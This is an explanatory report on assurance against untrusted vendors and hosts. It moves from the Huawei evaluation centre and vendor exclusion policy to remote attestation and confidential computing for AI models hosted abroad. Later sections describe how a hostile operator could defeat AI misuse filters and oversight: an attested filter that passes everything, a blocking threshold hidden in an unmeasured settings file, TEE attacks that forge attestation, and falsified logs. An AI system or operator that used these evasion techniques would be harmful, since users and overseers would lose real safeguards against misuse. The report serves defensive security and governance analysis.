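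Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Huawei poses 'significantly increased risk' to UK network operators* said the company took the concerns very seriously and had a high-level plan. The Board described the money as a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. It had reason to be sceptical, since similar promises from 2012 onwards had brought no improvement it could discern. It wanted to see better results across several versions of several products, because one good build would be very little evidence that the next would also be good.

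### What the evaluators could vouch for

Critics concluded from these reports that the arrangement was failing. An article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued that much of the testing might be irrelevant to British networks because the centre could not match the code it examined to the code in use. In a 2019 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Charles Parton argued that hiding a backdoor (a secret way into a system) is much easier than finding one, and that Chinese attackers had far greater resources than the centre. The NCSC told its critics in general that finding so many problems showed the model was working properly.

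The first criticism goes too far, because the evaluators tested the equipment and analysed binaries as well as source code. The count of unsafe copying functions, for example, came from a binary. Those results hold whatever source code Huawei supplied. Mismatched source code casts more doubt on the deeper analysis, especially any conclusion that a product was free of a particular kind of flaw.

The NCSC's reply is convincing about quality. The centre found hundreds of defects that Huawei had missed or ignored, told the operators about them and checked many of the repairs. It could say with confidence that specific products had specific flaws and that Huawei's engineering was poor. For some builds, it could also say that the released software came from the code it had inspected.

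But the reply does not answer Parton. Even evaluators who catch nine out of ten accidental flaws could be far less likely to catch a deliberate one, because the person who plants it can choose where to put it and make it look like a mistake. Huawei received the centre's findings, so a saboteur inside the company could have learned which kinds of flaw the evaluators tended to notice. Darroch's review observed that the vulnerabilities known in 2013 could be explained as genuine design weaknesses or coding errors. A careful saboteur would want evaluators to reach the same conclusion about a planted flaw, and poor code offers plenty of places to hide one.

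The centre therefore could not certify that a product had no hidden functions. The NCSC's view about state interference was probably sound for the defects it knew of, but could not cover defects nobody had found.

An evaluation also could not give much assurance about later versions. The target was one evaluation every two years, and patches rewrote large parts of a product, so the software in a network could soon differ greatly from what the centre had examined. The same would be true of an AI host that passed an inspection in January and updated its system software in February.

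No test could establish Huawei's intent, and the Chinese government could later have ordered even a well-meaning Huawei to act against Britain. Officials dealt with that possibility separately by classing Huawei as a high-risk vendor, a supplier that a government judges more likely to be used against it, regardless of the quality of its products.

### How American sanctions undid the arrangement

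In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The listing later covered Huawei's British subsidiary and therefore the centre. Some testing tools and equipment arrived late or were hard to get, but the centre kept to its programme.

A second American rule, in May 2020, did much more damage by restricting the supply to Huawei of items made with American technology, even if other companies made them abroad. The NCSC's published analysis identified two problems for the centre, one of them legal. While the centre belonged to a company on the US Entity List, Huawei apparently could not send it the affected equipment, or the designs and binaries needed to examine that equipment, without breaking American law.

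Huawei would also have to redesign its products. It could fit other companies' general-purpose processors into equipment designed for its own chips, which the NCSC considered risky given Huawei's record in software engineering. Or it could try to make chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. That equipment would be made with new, untested tools built under extreme time pressure, and the centre would have to examine those tools too. The NCSC warned that gaining confidence in such equipment might be impossible even with enough staff.

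The centre had spent ten years studying Huawei's designs and methods. It could judge a new release partly by comparing it with earlier ones, and it knew where Huawei's programmers tended to make mistakes. Much of that experience would be of little use for products built with different chips and tools.

In July 2020, the NCSC removed redesigned 5G equipment from its plan for managing the risks from Huawei, so operators could not use it. The plan still covered existing equipment and products that Huawei had not redesigned, but the government decided that Huawei's equipment should leave the 5G networks altogether. The NCSC made a temporary exception for fibre broadband because excluding Huawei would have left the country dependent on one established supplier, which it considered the greater danger. It warned operators, however, that it might not be able to gain enough assurance in the redesigned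 fibre equipment either.

Huawei and the NCSC solved the legal problem by moving the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, on 1 November 2020. The new company was not on the Entity List, although Huawei still owned it indirectly. Ernst & Young continued to audit its independence.

When the Board reported in June 2021, the centre still had 39 staff. Huawei had repaired every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, yet the evaluators kept finding the same kinds of problem in its engineering. The NCSC hoped that a new telecoms security law, then before Parliament, would raise the standard of all vendors' equipment and let the NCSC give better assurance about Huawei's. Huawei confirmed that the centre would keep its existing model for the rest of 2021. The Board expected far fewer new products to be submitted for evaluation, because the NCSC had advised operators to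 stop buying some of them.

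## Certifying products and excluding vendors

Huawei paid for a laboratory that examined only Huawei equipment, and few other countries have had anything like it. Most telephone companies rely on cheaper assurance. A laboratory can test a product against a published standard, auditors can examine how the vendor develops its products, and a government can decide whether the vendor itself is acceptable.

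Product tests, company audits and judgements about vendors cover different things, though people often confuse them. A test shows how one version of a product behaved in a laboratory. An audit shows whether the company follows sound procedures. Judging a vendor means considering what it might do in future, perhaps under orders, and good test results are weak evidence about that.

Nigeria Communications Week's *GSMA Reveals Progress on Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* lists the Chinese manufacturer ZTE with Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia among the vendors that completed the mobile industry's audit of their development processes. But the NCSC has advised British operators since April 2018 not to use ZTE equipment at all, according to *The Security of 5G*. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Ministry of Defence submitted that document as evidence to Parliament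 in April 2020, with a technical annex by the NCSC. The two findings are compatible because the auditors assessed whether ZTE had adequate procedures and followed them, while the NCSC considered what the Chinese state could do with ZTE's equipment inside British networks.

### What the industry scheme examines

The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) is the mobile industry's shared system for auditing vendors and testing their products. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, developed it with 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks.

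Under the scheme described in the GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), a vendor first writes down its procedures for designing, building, testing and maintaining products, and signs a statement that they meet the scheme's requirements. Auditors read the documents and normally visit the company to see whether its staff follow the procedures. A vendor that misses a single requirement fails the whole audit. Only the auditors see the internal procedures, so a vendor can earn some trust without showing its methods to customers or competitors.

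A vendor that passes can then send a product to a test laboratory. The laboratory checks evidence that the vendor used its audited procedures for this product, then tests the product. The tests come from Security Assurance Specifications (SCAS), which 3GPP writes for each type of network function, and from a general 3GPP catalogue that covers all types. The general tests include scanning for network services that should not be running, looking for publicly known flaws, and sending malformed messages to see whether the product crashes.

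Certification tests are good at catching careless mistakes, and buyers can compare products because every laboratory runs the same tests. They are much less likely to expose a function that stays inactive until it receives a specific message known only to the person who planted it.

The vendor chooses the laboratory and contracts with it directly. Slides by the GSMA (2023) describe the scheme as one the industry accepts and funds. Under the rules in the GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2023), the vendor also picked its auditor from a panel of two firms, and the GSMA did not review the reports it received. The 2025 rules leave the choice of auditor to the body that runs each version of the scheme, which may be a government agency.

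Examiners who want a vendor's future business have some reason to be lenient. Accreditation reduces this risk, as does the requirement to document tests well enough for others to repeat them. The Banbury centre's reports show that people on a vendor's payroll can criticize its products harshly, at least when a government agency supervises them.

A pass means that one release of a product succeeded in the listed tests and that the vendor built it using the procedures the auditors had seen. The next release needs a new evaluation. The scheme does not cover how the operator designs, runs and maintains its network. The GSMA states that nobody can guarantee that network equipment is free of backdoors or other undocumented functions, and that its scheme cannot do so either.

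### A national certificate for one release

The GSMA does not certify vendors or products, but a government can add its own certificate, as Germany has done since July 2022 through its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI says its scheme is the only one Germany permits for certifying core network components. A revision in July 2025 added a systematic vulnerability assessment.

These certificates apply to specific product releases. In June 2026, the network software company Mavenir (2026) announced one for "NRF CC 24.4.2 p4", a directory that parts of a 5G core network use to find each other. An operator that installs a later release cannot assume the certification result still holds.

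Germany responded to its doubts about vendors by restricting them rather than relying on certification. In July 2024, the government and the country's mobile operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from 5G core networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the two companies' management systems for the radio network by the end of 2029.

### The argument for exclusion

Supporters of excluding vendors argue roughly as follows:

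1. Testing cannot rule out hidden functions.
2. An update can change a product after its test.
3. A state can compel a vendor under its power to exploit its own products.
4. A country should therefore keep out vendors that a hostile state can compel, however well their products perform in tests.

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that tests can miss hidden functions, but this is equally true for every vendor. In its annex to the departments' evidence, the NCSC assumes that employees of any vendor might plant something without the company's knowledge, and mentions that it has been involved in such cases. Outsiders can also do this. Hackers added covert functions to products from Juniper Networks, an American company, and nobody discovered them for over a year. The limits of testing are therefore a reason to be wary of all equipment, and singling out Huawei requires further justification.

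Updates further weaken certification, because a deceptive vendor can supply a clean product for evaluation and change it later. Operators can test each update on a few machines first and prevent the vendor from installing anything itself. But delaying updates leaves known flaws open for longer, and a malicious update could be disguised as an urgent repair. Some vendors could tamper with the equipment without an update, because their staff log in to provide support. The operator can limit that access without replacing any equipment, so it is a weaker reason to exclude a vendor than it may seem.

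The difference between vendors is whether a state can compel them to cooperate. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Securing Europe's Telecom Supply Chain* (2026) bases its case for removal partly on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to help the state's intelligence services when told to. British officials had assumed since Huawei entered the market in 2003 that the Chinese state could direct any company based in China, so they did not regard the law as a turning point.

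The NCSC objects that the law also applies to the many thousands of people in China who work for Western vendors. All the major vendors also have Chinese companies in their supply chains. The NCSC argues that applying the premise even-handedly would probably exclude every vendor.

That objection goes too far, because sabotage is much harder to detect when a state compels the vendor itself rather than one of its engineers. An engineer compelled to sabotage Ericsson's software has to get the change past colleagues who are trying to build a secure product. If the state compels the company, its code reviewers, update service and support staff can all take part in the deception. Both are possible, but only some vendors are exposed to the second.

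### Whether compromised equipment must be kept out

Even if a state can compel a vendor, excluding that vendor is justified only if its equipment could do unacceptable harm wherever an operator put it. Simeon Gilding, a former official at the Australian Signals Directorate, came close to saying that 5G equipment could. His team studied what attackers could do if they could compel the maker of a 5G radio network, and concluded that they would be highly effective and that nobody would know. He also argued that as 5G networks matured, operators would move important functions closer to users, which would remove the distinction between the sensitive core and the less sensitive edge.

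The NCSC rejected both claims. It objected that Gilding's study covered only the attackers and not what defenders could do. It also pointed out that the international 5G standards define the core and the edge separately, with known connections between them. Small 5G base stations sit on lampposts and bus shelters, where anyone might tamper with them. The NCSC argued that if taking over one of these led inevitably to control of the core, nobody should build a 5G network with any vendor's equipment.

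The lamppost argument is a good one, but it shows how a safe network has to be built, not that operators will build one. The NCSC also cited its record of publicly exposing state attacks as evidence that defenders catch them. This is a weaker argument, because a list of detected attacks cannot show how many went unnoticed.

Critics of exclusion also point to intrusions that needed no help from a vendor. In 2018 the British government blamed the Russian state for attacks on telecoms networks, including one in Britain, and the NCSC attributed the successful intrusions to poor network design or operation. Salt Typhoon got into networks through American products. A country can therefore exclude every Chinese vendor and still have insecure networks. Exclusion could still help, though, because a hostile state might value a compliant vendor most in a crisis, when it wanted to shut a network down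 instead of quietly reading from it.

### The price of removal and the shortage of suppliers

GSMA Intelligence, the association's research arm, estimated that removing high-risk vendors' equipment from European networks would cost about €35 billion, or nearly €80 for each resident of the EU. The estimate relies on information from the operators who would have to pay, so they had a reason to overstate the cost. It covers fixed lines and the links between network sites as well as mobile networks. The Irregular Warfare Initiative accepts that the cost is serious but denies that it justifies depending on these vendors indefinitely. The cost depends heavily on the deadline, because operators replace old equipment anyway and more time lets them avoid scrapping machines that still work.

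A shortage of alternative suppliers is harder to solve with money. In 2020, only Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei could supply large 5G base stations in Britain at scale. The NCSC wanted each operator to use two vendors in its radio network, so that a fault in one vendor's equipment would not disable the whole network. It calculated that the country needed at least three vendors for this to work across all operators, and excluding Huawei would leave two. The NCSC expected makers of smaller base stations to need at least five years before they could compete.

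Excluding a vendor that a hostile state might direct can therefore create another risk, because a serious software fault at either of the remaining companies would affect more of the country. In 2018, a software flaw disrupted service for customers of the British operator O2 for several hours, with no attacker involved.

### Britain's limits on where equipment could go

Before the summer of 2020, Britain tried to avoid this exchange. The advice that the NCSC (2020) first published on 28 January allowed high-risk vendors into the networks under several conditions:

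- They could not supply the core of the network, or equipment at sensitive locations.
- They could supply at most 35% of the access network, the outer part that connects users.
- They could not supply safety-related networks in other critical infrastructure, such as power stations.
- The NCSC had to have a plan for managing the risks from each such vendor.

The UK government's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020) explains that the core of a telecoms network carries out functions such as checking users' identities and routing calls. A hidden function in the core could expose or disrupt communications across the country, while one in a base station affects only the phones connected to it, provided that the rest of the network does not trust the base station too much. The rule against high-risk vendors applied to core functions wherever they were located, including any that an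 operator moved to a site near its users.

The 35% cap mainly addressed dependence on Huawei. The government believed that technical measures could reduce the danger from backdoors, but that none would help if the country could not run its networks without the company. The NCSC called the figure a judgement, not a scientific calculation. It applied the cap to geographical coverage, expected traffic and the power of the base stations, so that an operator couldn't comply by using Huawei equipment in every city and another vendor's in the countryside.

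British policy dealt with planted functions mainly by limiting where a vendor's equipment could be used. Officials assumed that China could compel Huawei to cooperate and that any equipment could fail or be compromised, so they asked how to build a network that would contain the damage. The Banbury centre was part of the plan for Huawei, but none of the limits depended on the centre declaring a product free of hidden functions.

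The ban on ZTE came from the same reasoning. The NCSC's plan separated parts of the network so that Huawei equipment in different places could not easily work together unnoticed. Officials had to assume that the Chinese state would control both Huawei and ZTE. A second supplier normally makes a network more resilient, but ZTE equipment on the other side of one of those separations would have weakened the defence by putting the same potential adversary on both sides.

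An AI developer can make less use of this approach because one operator controls every machine in the data centre abroad, so there is hardly any outer part of the system to which the developer could confine that operator. The developer can keep some functions at home, but anything that must read each request before the model answers is hard to move there without delaying the service.

### From limits to removal

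The January limits began as technical advice, which the government promised to put into law (Conradi, Keogh and Santos, 2020). Three months later, the NCSC still held that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

On 14 July 2020, the government nevertheless told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that its decisions that year would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. BT had already estimated that complying with the January cap would cost it £500 million. In 2021, the government gained the legal power to enforce the removal, and it issued binding directions in October 2022.

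The NCSC changed its advice because of the American sanctions on Huawei, not because of a test result. Officials still believed that a well-built network could contain a suspect base station, but they concluded that they could no longer understand the redesigned equipment well enough to manage it. This suggests that limits on where the equipment could be used in a network had depended on the evaluation centre more than the January policy implied.

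### The European Union's unfinished law

The EU also published its non-binding 5G security "toolbox" in January 2020. It recommended that governments assess the risk from each supplier, restrict high-risk suppliers and exclude them from critical parts of the network where necessary, and make sure that operators did not depend on one company. By June 2023, ten of the 27 member states had restricted suppliers.

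On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to make the restrictions compulsory. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) describes a procedure in which the Commission, or at least three member states, could request a joint risk assessment of a supply chain. Once the EU had published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from the key parts of their networks.

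The proposal would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as sources of cyber security risk, and suppliers with ties to those countries could then have counted as high-risk. Member states dropped this provision in late November because they feared economic retaliation from China, according to Politico reporting summarised in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026). They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

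Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that the governments have also asked for a looser deadline that reflects the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. This would lower the cost, but an operator that had chosen to depend heavily on a risky supplier might be given more time.

Huawei could still face removal after the designation of countries is dropped, but such decisions may be harder to justify. The main reason for treating Huawei differently from Ericsson is that the Chinese state can compel it, and regulators will now have to argue this for each company while trying not to single out China.

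### What remained in American networks

US federal agencies and their contractors may not buy or use Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the Federal Communications Commission lists both companies as an unacceptable risk to national security. Congress has also paid smaller carriers to replace the two companies' equipment they already had. It provided $1.9 billion at first and about $3.1 billion more in December 2024, after approved costs had reached nearly $5 billion.

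Banning a company's equipment does not necessarily remove the company from a network. In *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote that the August findings that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had footholds showed how hard it is for agencies to deal with risks inside complex private networks. Much of what matters in those networks is in contracts and equipment rooms that the government does not routinely see.

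An AI developer that wanted to exclude a vendor from its foreign data centre would face the same problem with fewer powers. It could write the exclusion into the contract, but it would normally rely on the operator's own inventory to learn which companies had supplied the servers, network cards and management software. If it distrusts the operator, it has no more reason to trust that inventory than the host's other reports.

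## Proving which software is running

The Banbury evaluators could show, for a few builds, that a binary came from the source code they had read. Someone still had to check that a telephone company's equipment was running that binary, but the company could do this itself. A developer whose model runs in a foreign data centre has nobody there it trusts to check, and it can't rely on a hash from the server's own software, because that software could report a false one.

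In attestation, the processor records which software it loads and signs a statement about it, using a key that the operator should be unable to extract. AI systems combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that should keep code and data secret and unaltered even from the machine's operator. The industry calls this combination confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for running AI models this way, assumes that an attacker controls everything on the host outside the TEE, including its other software and its network, since a hostile operator would have at least that much control.

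### From measurement to decryption key

When the server starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the operating system, and so on. A security chip combines each new measurement with the value it already holds:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means the chip joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. Software can add to this value but cannot return it to an earlier state, so an altered hypervisor leaves a trace even if every program loaded after it is genuine. For a TEE, the processor measures whatever is loaded into the protected area at launch.

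The chip then signs the final value. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that the manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, which is used to certify the key that signs the statements. A chain of certificates links the secret key to the manufacturer's root key. Without that chain, a verifier would know only that some key had signed the statement. The verifier also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the host cannot reuse an old statement from when it was running the right software.

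Next, the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. A customer who lets the cloud company check its own servers is still trusting the cloud company, as Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) points out. In its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI developer Cohere says it uses an outside verifier, Intel Trust Authority, for one of its products. That removes the cloud company from the check, but if the server has an Intel processor, the verifier is also the chip's manufacturer.

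In the last step, the developer releases the key to the model weights only if the check passes, so an operator that loads different software cannot read them. The developer sends the weights to the data centre encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its signed statement. If the statement passes the check, the key server uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key so that only that program can open it. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the same sequence of evidence, validation and key release.

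The developer has three options for the key server. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the company could technically use it to decrypt the weights. The developer can also run a key server itself, which means building it securely and connecting it to the data centre over the internet. The third option is to put the key server inside a TEE, which is difficult to engineer. For the data centre abroad, a key server at home is the obvious choice, and the developer can keep it offline except when a server needs to load the model.

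Customers can protect their requests in a similar way. The technician's software would check the statement and then encrypt the question so that only the program in the TEE could read it. The question would stay encrypted as it passed through the operator's other machines.

### Linking the measurement to source code

A matching measurement shows only that the server loaded a particular binary. Showing that the binary was built from particular readable source code is the problem of binary equivalence, which Huawei's evaluators worked on for years. The problem is much easier to solve if programmers plan for it.

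A reproducible build produces exactly the same binary no matter who runs it. The programmers specify every input by its hash, including the compiler, the libraries and the scripts. An outsider can then build the program, calculate its measurement and compare it with the one the processor signed.

If a build is reproducible, the developer, the operator or a customer can build the program that runs in the TEE, because the others can repeat the build and compare the results. Without that check, the operator and the customers cannot be sure that a program built by the developer keeps their data private, and the developer cannot be sure that one built by the operator doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage must be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the TEE. Where that is impossible, they suggest analysing the binary directly or using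 a program that an outside group has built and vouched for.

Few complex programs meet this standard today. It also leaves Ken Thompson's problem unsolved, because everyone who repeats the build uses the same compiler.

Reviewing one software release does not protect users from a different one later, so some companies keep a public log of approved software. The log is tamper-evident, so its keeper can add measurements but cannot secretly remove any. Apple publishes every production build of its cloud AI software in such a log, and its customers' devices will not communicate with a server whose measurement is missing. The log does not stop a company from publishing bad software, but it makes it hard to give one customer a doctored version in secret, because the company would have to list that version where researchers could find it.

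Ordinary servers are harder to check because they run many combinations of firmware, operating systems and settings, and manufacturers rarely publish the correct measurements. A TEE that runs a single fixed program is easier to check because it has only one correct measurement. VentureBeat reports that 75% of organisations in a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC and an industry group were adopting confidential computing, though most of those were still running pilots. In the same survey, 84% of respondents had problems validating attestation.

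### Designs for AI models

Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic published design principles rather than a running service. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about an open system for ordinary server hardware, calls their work a high-level design. One useful principle is that the program in the TEE should be a general loader with no secrets of its own. The developer can then publish the loader's source code while keeping the weights private. The same loader can also run many models, so reviewers do not have to start again for each new model.

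The best-known working system is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and a Google security chip. This closely resembles the foreign data centre example, because one company controls the software while another owns the machines.

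Apple supplements the TEE with other safeguards. It counts everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish all the binaries. It keeps a permanent list of the Google hardware in the system to make it harder to slip in a tampered server. Where a compromised component could expose users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker would normally have to defeat both. Outside researchers can examine live servers in a research mode.

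When Apple announced the system, it said it would phase in the full protections during a preview that summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Apple also had Google's help in building the system, whereas a hostile operator would be unlikely to help or to let researchers inspect its servers.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect users from the people who run it, so its servers should keep no data from a request after answering it. A developer who wanted to detect misuse spread over many sessions would need to keep records that Apple deliberately doesn't.

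Large models are harder to protect because they need many GPUs, and the weights have to travel between them. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own TEE and attestation, and it can encrypt its connection to the main processor, but protecting a single GPU is not enough for a model spread across dozens. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, including the links between them. VentureBeat describes it as the first system to do this. Model size is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, although nearly everything in the rack depends on one manufacturer.

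### Proving that a model passed a test

Attestation can also show that the model answering a user is the one that passed a particular safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for companies and auditors that do not trust each other. The company loads its encrypted model into a TEE, the auditor loads an encrypted test, and neither can see what the other supplied. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

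Later, a second TEE serves the model to users. It first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and stops if it does not. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, AWS's version of a TEE, which could not use a GPU. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

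| | In the enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining cost came from running the model without a GPU. In total, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The 21.7-fold figure in the paper's summary compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

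If answers averaged 200 tokens, serving a million requests a day would cost $11,600 in these enclaves and $240 on the GPU, and would take about 1,260 enclave machines instead of a dozen GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

The design also lets a company test a compressed model and then serve the full one, with a signed proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. Compression can change how a model behaves, so the score is weaker evidence about the full model than a direct test would be.

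### A truthful statement about an empty filter

Suppose the operator of the foreign data centre offers to supply the misuse filter, and the developer agrees on condition that the filter runs in a TEE. The operator writes a program that ignores each request and returns "allowed". It then publishes the source code, makes the build reproducible and enters the measurement in a public log.

The developer asks for a signed statement, and every check succeeds. The signature is genuine, the random number is fresh and the measurement matches the log. The operator has told the truth throughout, but if 100 of that day's million requests ask for help with a weapon, all 100 reach the model, each with valid proof that the filter ran.

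Anyone who read the source code would notice the problem at once, but the operator could hide it better. It could write a real filter that scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above a limit, then store the limit in a settings file that the measurement does not cover. With the limit set to 2, the filter blocks nothing, although its source code and binary both look right. Gloria Z notes that the security company Trail of Bits emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

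A filter that runs unaltered may still miss unsafe content. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves that a named public filter ran before an answer went out. The system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the answer or the signed statement. But the content filter in their experiment recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. At that rate, 46 of the 100 dangerous requests would still get through. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as a proof of safety.

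Attestation still helps here because it lets the developer test the filter somewhere else. The developer can run the identical binary at home with the same settings and send it thousands of harmful requests. If the measurement covers everything that affects the filter, the results also apply to the copy abroad.

### Keys, power and facts from outside

A signed statement is only as reliable as the chip maker's control of its keys. Someone who obtained the right keys could produce valid statements about any software, even without the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list stolen signing keys among the risks that the designer of an AI service inherits and cannot remove. A government might also order a manufacturer to certify a false key, and the verifier would not detect it.

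Attestation cannot keep a service running either. The operator controls the electricity and the network, so it can switch off a server or discard requests. Schnabl and colleagues' design does not cover such attacks. Switching off a misuse filter need not be dangerous if the model runs in the same TEE, because the model stops too. But a hospital that relies on the model would lose access to it.

The program in the TEE also receives information about the outside world through the operator's machines. Encryption can stop the operator from altering a message from a known sender, but it doesn't show whether the message is true. If a customer claims to be a chemical company, the processor can prove that the program received the claim and processed it correctly, but someone outside the TEE has to check whether the company exists.

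Finally, each statement covers only one protected environment. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second, unmonitored one beside it, and the first would not detect it. Encrypting the weights limits this danger because the key server would not unlock them for the second environment. Open-weight models lack this barrier because the operator can simply download the weights.

### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

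Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections that attestation depends on. Unmitigated Risk counts more than 50 distinct attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) since 2017. Four recent attacks affected the kinds of server processors that cloud companies use for confidential computing.

| Finding | What failed | Was physical access necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Secrecy of signing keys on Intel and AMD systems, and therefore attestation | Yes |
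| StackWarp, January 2026 | Protection of running programs from interference on AMD processors | No |
| TDXRay, 2026 | Secrecy of users' prompts to a language model on Intel processors | No |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Assurance that data in memory is up to date on Intel and AMD systems, and attestation on Intel's | Yes, briefly |

According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the protected environment in the main processor. In the TDXRay study, researchers recovered prompts word for word without breaking any encryption. They needed only control of the host's system software, which is the kind of control TEEs are meant to protect against.

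*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to attestation. It showed that a server with an Intel processor could run a malicious program while producing a valid statement that it was running a trusted one. The attacker needed control of the server's software and one short visit to install inexpensive hardware.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on another weakness, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A user's device could verify a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one without detecting the switch. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the signed statement to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's private AI service was among the systems affected.

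The chip makers had already excluded attacks like TEE.fail from their security promises. Intel (2025) said the finding did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no fix, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. Buyers can easily miss this exclusion. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, repeats a vendor's description of such enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access". By contrast, an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights called for TEEs with protection against physical attacks for models with dangerous capabilities.

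The exclusion is reasonable if an honest cloud company keeps its servers in locked rooms and monitors who enters. An outside criminal would then have to get past the building's security as well as the processor's protections. But the operator of the foreign data centre can open its own servers at any time. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. A government order could therefore make an honest operator as much of a threat as a hostile one.

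### Who still has to be trustworthy

Attestation removes many people from the trusted computing base. The developer no longer has to rely on the operator's administrators to report which software is running. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can still shut the service down, but will find it much harder to replace a filter or copy the weights unnoticed. Unmitigated Risk concludes that most organisations are safer with confidential computing than without it, which seems right for a developer whose main worry is a break-in at an honest company.

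The developer must instead trust the tools that build the protected program and the people who review it. It must also trust whoever approves the measurements and runs the key server, although it can do both jobs itself. Above all, it must trust the chip maker to have designed the processor correctly and kept its keys safe. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS is responsible for both the protective hardware and the data centre, so a developer that distrusts AWS gains little from a statement signed by AWS's own system.

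This raises the same question governments asked about Huawei: which state could compel the manufacturer? Gloria Z argues that countries checking each other's AI systems probably could not accept chip makers all based in one country. Using several manufacturers helps with proof, because a false statement would have to fool all of them. But it can make secrecy worse, as Schnabl and colleagues note, because if the same confidential model runs on several kinds of TEE, breaking any one of them exposes it.

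The developer must also still trust the operator, because the manufacturers do not promise that their hardware will withstand someone who can open the server. If it does not, it would need somebody else to control physical access to the machines, and it has nobody to do that in the foreign data centre.

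## What a log from an untrusted host is worth

Attestation can show a developer which program a server has loaded, provided nobody has tampered with the hardware. It does not show what happened afterwards, so the developer has to rely on the log, which the operator of the data centre abroad keeps on its own disks.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines six claims that companies commonly make about their AI agents, including that the logs are "complete and tamper-proof". That phrase covers four properties, and a log can have some of them without the others.

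| Property | How a host operator could violate it | What cryptography can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change an entry unnoticed | Replace the technician's question with a different one a week later | Expose the change to anyone who holds a fingerprint of the log from before it |
| Nobody can delete an entry unnoticed | Remove the technician's question | Expose the gap, on the same condition |
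| Every event has an entry | Answer a request and never record it | Nothing |
| Each entry is true | Record a refusal when the model answered | Show whose key signed the entry |

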